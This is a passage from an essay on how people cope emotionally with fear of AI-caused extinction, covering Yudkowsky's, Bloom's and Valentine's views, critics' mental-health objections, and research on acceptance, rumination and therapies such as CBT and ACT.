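Accepting an emotion as fitting doesn't oblige anyone to keep it at full strength. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she was drawn to the idea that being afraid all the time is correct, because "It's proportionate to the truth." When he asked her to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt, she said she would turn it way down, though not to zero. Under Bloom's rules, she could do this by taking weekends off, but not by talking herself into a lower P(doom). This doesn't contradict the fourth premise, which is only that she needn't suppress her fear. She might still be better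 off with less of it.

In the companion post, Bloom is stricter with himself. He writes that it feels appropriate to feel bad about a world in a bad state, and that he wants to stop only because the world has improved. His view is closer to the *Twelve Virtues*, which treats feeling emotions that fit the facts as a duty, than to "Feeling Rational", which permits it.

### Moods that don't follow the world

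People who worry about AI risk react to it in different ways. In March 2026 Michelle Hutchinson, a member of the effective altruism community, described her friends' reactions. One was depressed for a couple of months after AI advanced faster than expected. Another feels as though he is crossing a very high glass bridge, fine while he looks ahead and dizzy when he looks down. A third expects doom but stays calm by thinking "we will win". That may be the sort of self-deception Bloom rules out, unless she uses the thought only to set her mood and doesn't let it change her estimate of the risk.

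Hutchinson fears mostly for her son. When a friend's spouse developed a condition with a 1% chance of being fatal, it hit her hard, although she isn't confident that the risk to humanity is even that low. Remembering that AI might, on average, lengthen her son's life reassures her. She worries that dwelling on the possibility of his death would break her, and she reminds herself that her duty is to improve the world, not to feel its sadness. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of staring at it.

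Hutchinson's approach may be compatible with Bloom's advice not to look away, though the two seem to disagree. She still wants to estimate the probabilities and picture the dangers concretely, but she limits how long she dwells on her feelings about them. If this keeps her able to work, it passes Bloom's test for shifting attention.

Soares goes further and advises people to stop setting their "grim-o-meter" by the state of the world. He thinks grimness should help people buckle down when the work in front of them gets hard, and that they can relax when the work allows. A person can draw resolve from everything wrong with the world and then enjoy an afternoon picnic.

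The limited range of our emotions doesn't by itself prove Soares's point. A smoke alarm with only one volume can't show how big a fire is, but it should still go off when there is one. His better argument is practical. A mood that followed the world's troubles would either be stuck at its worst or swing with distant events, and neither would help anyone. This counts against a duty to feel grim in proportion to the danger, but it doesn't show that a person who weeps about AI has made a mistake.

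### Yudkowsky's methods of sanity

Yudkowsky now expects AI to end the world, and people often ask how he copes. In December 2025, he described three methods in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, though he thought almost no one else could copy them.

Yudkowsky's first method for staying sane comes from his distaste for cliché. He finds a character who goes mad as the world ends predictable, and as the author of his own life he declines to write himself that way. His second method is to remember that the end of the world isn't about him. He sympathises with President Truman's anger at the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, because he thinks Oppenheimer was trying to make nuclear weapons a story about his own remorse.

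The third is simply to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky explains it by describing how he sometimes gets out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't deceiving himself about how likely he is to get up. Likewise, he avoids picturing himself doing anything stupid or dramatic as the end approaches. He warns that people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to go insane may start to behave that way because they expect to. He offers only introspection as evidence and tells readers who can't find anything like this in their minds not to force an interpretation.

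Yudkowsky doesn't extend the method to all suffering. Touching a hot stove hurts whatever the person expects, and he allows that some suffering may be just as direct. He hasn't looked for a way to become indifferent to bad things, and he doubts that it would end well. He calls doing crazy things because the world is ending "a skill issue", but he makes an exception for medical problems. If someone does crazy things because their brain is producing too little of a neurotransmitter, they may not be able to fix the problem by thinking, and medication may be easier and more effective.

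Yudkowsky now says that dramatic feelings are "not mostly what I am about", and that dwelling on how the end of the world affects him would mean thinking about something that matters much less. This can look like a reversal, because "Feeling Rational" (2007) defended strong feeling against people who find it embarrassing. He would fail Muehlhauser's test for a missing mood, although he clearly believes in the danger.

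The two posts are compatible. "Feeling Rational" permits strong feeling without demanding a display of it, and the 2025 post objects to drama without calling sorrow a mistake. Even in 2007, Yudkowsky described responding to something terrible by picturing humanity's past and future, not by examining his own distress. His account of where reactions come from has changed, however. In 2007 he traced emotions to a person's model of reality. In 2025 he adds that some reactions come from people's expectations about themselves, so correcting their beliefs about AI wouldn't remove those reactions.

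The later post is harder to reconcile with the instruction in the *Twelve Virtues* to seek out the fitting emotion and feel it fully. It could also bring back the embarrassment that "Feeling Rational" tried to remove, because a reader who cries about AI might easily conclude that she has made the end of the world about herself.

One commenter objected that avoiding craziness isn't enough, because "staying sane requires also knowing what to do". People whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world won't know what to do if the world is going to end, even if they have no urge to do anything dramatic. Someone replied with a minimal plan, "Stay still, die quietly", which is at least better than going crazy and which people can follow until they think of something better. Another commenter thought this was too low a standard, since sanity also means taking in new information and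 acting sensibly on it. For instance, a journalist who asks how Yudkowsky is coping may be giving him a chance to influence the public, which he could miss by treating the question as a cliché.

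## Mental-health objections and the evidence

Fear of AI can come from well-formed beliefs and still keep someone awake every night for a year. Some critics think the fear harms people even when it is rational. Others think its real source is something other than AI, or that AI isn't dangerous enough to justify it.

### Distress from another source

In late 2022 a LessWrong writer called Valentine published "Here's the exit", a post for readers worn down by talk of AI doom. He argues that their terror comes from some other pain and that AI only gives it a subject. He compares constant thinking about AI to an alcoholic's drinking, because it distracts people from a sensation they can't bear and leaves the cause untouched, so it becomes a habit. He advises readers to pause when the thoughts come, feel the fear in the body for a few seconds, and then carry on with the day. He insists he isn't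 denying that AI risk is real.

Valentine offers a test "in the spirit of feeling rationally". If your body is preparing for an emergency, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you have misperceived your situation. One commenter answered with the case of someone locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days unless they find the door's five-digit code. Trying every code at one a second would take about 28 hours, so no particular minute matters much, but alarm hardly seems like a misperception. Another reader replied that a pounding heart prepares you for an attacker, and there isn't one in the room. That is a fair point about panic, but it doesn't apply to a steadier fear, which you can feel without sensing that the danger is minutes away.

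Many commenters thought Valentine's description fit some people, but that he wrote as if it fit everyone. One said their inner experience was nothing like this, "Not even a little", and that they still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another objected that the argument works against caring about anything, since one could equally tell a Red Sox fan that he is addicted to suffering. But several readers recognised themselves. One said the advice would once have been tremendously good for them, although they still think AI may kill everyone. Another knew two people who seemed to have an anxiety disorder but blamed their distress on environmental destruction, and so didn't seek help. One reader suggested listing a dozen signs of the pattern and counting how many people show them, which would be better evidence than personal reports.

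Even if Valentine is right about someone with a long history of anxiety, that person may still be correct that AI is dangerous and have good reasons for thinking so. But if she would have felt the same dread about whatever subject she came across, it didn't arise from those reasons, and she has no grounds under Yudkowsky's definition for calling it rational.

Valentine's objection also covers less than his post suggests. One reader worried that they weren't alarmed enough, because when they pictured the catastrophe they felt something closer to calm sadness than to panic. Valentine replied that he was much less concerned about "heart-wrenching grief" than about nervousness, because he was objecting to the body's state of alarm. Someone pointed out that the post hadn't made this distinction. Given the distinction, Valentine has little disagreement with people who defend their grief.

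### Rumination and compulsive worry

A commenter on Bloom's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compared constant attention to doom with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people repeat rituals to relieve an intrusive fear. Here the ritual is mental, and the person keeps arguing the case for doom in slightly different ways, hoping that some missing insight will finally change how they feel. The commenter also described a moral version, in which someone who thinks everyone else is ignoring the danger may feel bound to keep believing in it for as many hours a day as possible.

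Telling such a person that their fear is rational could make this worse, because it seems to give them a reason to continue. But Yudkowsky's definition gives no reason to repeat the thinking that produced an emotion. Someone who works through the arguments on Monday and settles on 30% will learn nothing by going through them again every night until Friday. That is rumination, or repeatedly dwelling on a distressing subject without reaching a new conclusion or taking action. One of Valentine's readers, who had done a lot of it, called it a form of escapism and wrote that being able to stop was a key step towards making progress on AI risk itself.

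Bloom accepts more risk of rumination than Yudkowsky's definition requires. He thinks almost everyone spends too little time looking at the danger, so he would rather err by looking too much, even if it hurts him a bit. That could be bad advice for a reader prone to compulsions. But if readers are chronically anxious about doom or can't think about anything else, he guesses that they have a mental-health problem as well as feelings that reality partly justifies. He recommends exposure and response prevention for them, a treatment in which patients face whatever triggers their fear and refrain from the ritual that relieves it.

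Bloom and the commenter would use the treatment differently. Bloom would have people face the painful feelings and the things that provoke them. The commenter suggests spending one to five minutes privately making the best case that P(doom) is close to zero. For someone whose ritual is rehearsing the case for doom, this may well be the more frightening exercise. Considering a case for a few minutes isn't the same as believing it, so the exercise isn't the self-deception Bloom forbids. Anyone who wants an accurate P(doom) has to consider that case anyway.

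### The costs of constant fear

Spencer Greenberg's objection, made in his interview with Rodriguez, applies even if the danger is real. He says fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and that staying in that state harms the body and the mind and can upset digestion. He compares people working on AI risk to athletes who care only about winning at the Olympics but still rest, because straining to the limit every day would make them slower. He has seen a pattern of "boom and bust", in which people get scared, work too hard and then burn out.

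Greenberg accepts that guilt and self-criticism often get people to work. That makes them frightening to give up, so he suggests trying other motives, such as a friend's company or a promised reward, on small tasks first. He also warns that people who open social media to rest often come away more alarmed. He suggests replacing the scrolling with something restful, such as a walk, because more work would leave the need for rest unmet.

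These points concern whether fear is useful, and Yudkowsky could agree with them without changing his definition. But Greenberg's claim that constant fear damages judgement matters by Yudkowsky's own standard. A frightened, sleepless researcher who reasons badly will form less accurate beliefs about AI, and the emotions that follow from those beliefs will be less rational too. Even someone who cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to take time off.

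Greenberg's team surveyed about 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Some said that starting concrete work had made them less anxious. That may be true, though less anxious people may also find it easier to start. The survey is also small and combines people who fear a future catastrophe with people distressed by existing factory farms.

### The objection that the danger isn't real

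Some critics think the distress is needless because the belief behind it is false. According to Jo's psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), Johnson and Verdicchio argued in 2017 that anxiety about AI comes from misunderstanding. In their view, people picture AI systems acting alone and forget the humans involved, and they misunderstand both what autonomy means in a computer and how technology develops.

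Johnson and Verdicchio dispute the danger but not Yudkowsky's principle, so if they are right, the fear is irrational by his definition as well as theirs. Their paper is also too old to cover newer AI systems.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the fear of extinction from AI, since some of the machine-learning researchers Muehlhauser met shared the belief behind that fear. Jo cites research in which people who understood AI better were less anxious about it, but that research measured anxiety about AI in general.

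### Evidence on acceptance, suppression and rumination

The research closest to Yudkowsky's argument is about whether people accept their feelings or judge them. In *The Psychological Health Benefits of Accepting Negative Emotions and Thoughts*, Ford, Lam and colleagues (2017) asked people how often statements like "I tell myself I shouldn't be feeling the way that I'm feeling" were true of them. People who judged themselves this way less often scored higher for acceptance. As a young man, Yudkowsky had a similar doubt about strong feeling.

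Among 1,003 undergraduates, those who scored higher for acceptance had fewer symptoms of depression (correlations between −0.43 and −0.49) and less anxiety (between −0.41 and −0.57). A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. In a second study, 156 women gave a three-minute speech on camera about their qualifications for a job. The more accepting women felt less negative emotion, but the correlation was only −0.20, so acceptance accounted for about 4% of the variation. In a third study, 222 adults from the Denver area kept a diary of their daily stresses for two weeks. Six months later, those who had scored higher for acceptance at the start had fewer symptoms of depression (−0.34) and less anxiety (−0.44).

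Accepting a situation, by contrast, had almost no relationship with mental health. Ford called it a "double-edged sword" in the University of Toronto's *Don't brood or wallow when feeling bad, U of T study says*, because it can help people stop fighting what they can't control but can also lead to "passive resignation". So a person can accept her dread of AI and still campaign against the companies building it.

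These correlations can't show that acceptance causes better mental health. People with milder feelings may simply find them easier to accept. Every woman in the speech study did the same task, so easier lives can't explain the accepting women's results, but an anxious woman would still find the speech harder. The six-month study adjusted for stress, income, gender and ethnicity, but not for participants' mental health at the start, so the people who were well at the end may have been well all along. Ford and colleagues call for experiments that change how much people accept their feelings. They also cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which telling people to accept their emotions reduced negative feeling about as well as other strategies did.

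At least one experiment points the other way. In *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material* (2009), people who practised acceptance felt more negative emotion a week later. Those who practised suppression were more likely to have no intrusive memories of the material, but they also remembered less of it and responded less to pleasant things. The paper recommends "a small dose of 'stiff upper lip'" at times. Someone who has to give a talk the day after bad news about AI might reasonably take that advice.

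The evidence that rumination is harmful is stronger than the evidence that acceptance helps. A meta-analysis of 114 studies by Aldao and colleagues linked rumination, suppression and avoidance to anxiety, depression and eating disorders, according to *Differential Associations of Cognitive Emotion Regulation Strategies with Depression, Anxiety, and Insomnia*. *Emotion Regulation Predicts Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents* describes a more recent meta-analysis by Cavicchioli and colleagues of studies that followed children and adolescents over time, in which harmful strategies predicted later symptoms but helpful ones didn't. Part of the apparent benefit of acceptance may also come from ruminating less. When Ford and colleagues adjusted for rumination in one of their student samples, the correlation between acceptance and depression shrank from −0.43 to −0.26.

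Most of this research is about ordinary stress, so it may have little bearing on how people respond to a threat to their lives. A 2025 study of adults born with heart disease, *How Emotion Regulation and Illness Identity Shape Mental Health*, comes closer, because the patients are right to think they are ill. Of everything the study measured, rumination was associated with the most depression and anxiety, and acceptance with the least. But doctors can tell heart patients a good deal about their prognosis, and the illness doesn't threaten everyone they know. None of these studies selected participants for a high P(doom).

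Ford's results bear on whether people are merely permitted to feel strongly or have a duty to. In permitting strong feeling, Yudkowsky asks people to stop telling themselves that their feelings are wrong, and the results are at least consistent with that doing some good. They don't support a duty to feel grief fully. A woman who tells herself that she ought to be more upset about AI is also telling herself that her feelings are wrong.

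### Surveys of anxiety about AI

One in four Americans feels anxious about AI, according to a survey that KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reported in September. The survey came from Thriveworks, which sells therapy and so has an interest in the result. The larger problem is that people can be anxious about AI because they expect to lose their jobs, dislike being watched, or think AI will kill them.

Academic surveys often combine these fears too. The standard questionnaire has four parts, which *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* lists as learning, job loss, "sociotechnical blindness" and "AI configuration", meaning fear of AI applications themselves. None is specifically about extinction. Researchers disagree about what "sociotechnical blindness" measures, although it might seem the part most likely to cover extinction. The healthcare paper describes it as people's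 lack of knowledge about AI applications. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* describes it as concern about misuse and unforeseen social consequences, and Jo describes it as concern about dependence on AI and the exclusion of humans.

In January 2025, 3,270 adults in Germany answered the questionnaire for *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*. Their average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147. A translator afraid of unemployment and a father afraid for his children's lives could easily get the same score.

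Researchers can measure the two fears separately. Jo distinguishes fear of losing one's job from fear of catastrophe, and describes an earlier scheme by Li and Huang that lists existential risk as one of eight kinds of AI anxiety. But the evidence Jo cites on psychiatric symptoms doesn't separate them. In a study of 217 Romanian adults, stress about AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety and 10% of the variation in depression. The researchers used a general measure of stress about technology, so the study is very weak evidence about fear of extinction. They also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the stress caused the symptoms.

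Fear of being displaced by AI and fear of extinction call for different treatment. The psychologist Elaine Ryan told Business Insider that people keep asking her, "Where do I fit now?", according to Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*. Retraining might help people who ask this, because they still expect to have a future, but it wouldn't help someone who expects everyone to die.

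Therapists' reports leave the same ambiguity. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (October 2026), Coleman quoted Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses fears about AI at work. Thompson said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career and that it affected even clients who don't work in tech. Her account is good evidence that the subject has reached therapy, but it doesn't show how common the fear is, and "existential" may refer to human survival or to a client's sense of purpose.

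### Treating a thought that may be true

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) treats distress partly by helping patients identify the thoughts behind it, look at the evidence for them and consider alternatives. In Jo's example, a patient who thinks "AI will completely replace my job" comes to think that AI may automate some tasks while her judgement and sense of responsibility still matter. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to evaluate beliefs first and then arrive at emotions. But CBT aims to relieve distress, and an honest look at the evidence might increase it, which Yudkowsky would accept but a therapist might consider a failure of the session.

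Greenberg thinks the exercise is unhelpful for people who have already studied AI risk at length. They have considered the evidence and still think the outlook is bad. But CBT can help them test other thoughts. For example, a researcher who is right that AI is dangerous may be wrong to think she will let everyone down if she takes Saturday off.

CBT also uses exposure, and Jo suggests that anxious patients gradually try AI tools, starting with simple tasks such as summarising a document. This makes sense for someone who fears being unable to learn the tools, because each success is evidence against that fear. But it doesn't test the fear of extinction, because people with a high P(doom) already expect to complete such tasks unharmed.

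Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), one of the therapies Bloom drew on, doesn't require the patient to settle whether a thought is true. In an exercise called defusion, she changes "I will fail because of AI" to "I am having the thought that I will fail because of AI" to keep the thought from controlling what she does. She then asks herself what she cares about and acts on it even while anxious. A father who fears for his daughter might notice the thought that she won't grow up, and take her swimming anyway.

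ACT therapists agree with Yudkowsky that people needn't get rid of a painful feeling before they can live well, but they set aside the question he puts first, whether the belief is accurate. Defusion is compatible with his view as long as the patient still answers that question at some point, since a patient who uses the exercise to dismiss every alarming thought could dismiss a correct one.

Studies of treatment for AI anxiety are scarce, as Jo acknowledges, so the evidence for either therapy comes mostly from its use with other kinds of distress. Jo also asks clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat, but they have no agreed probability of extinction to compare it with. They can more easily find out whether the patient is sleeping, working and seeing friends, and whether she has thought about suicide. If she has, she needs help whatever the true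 level of risk from AI.
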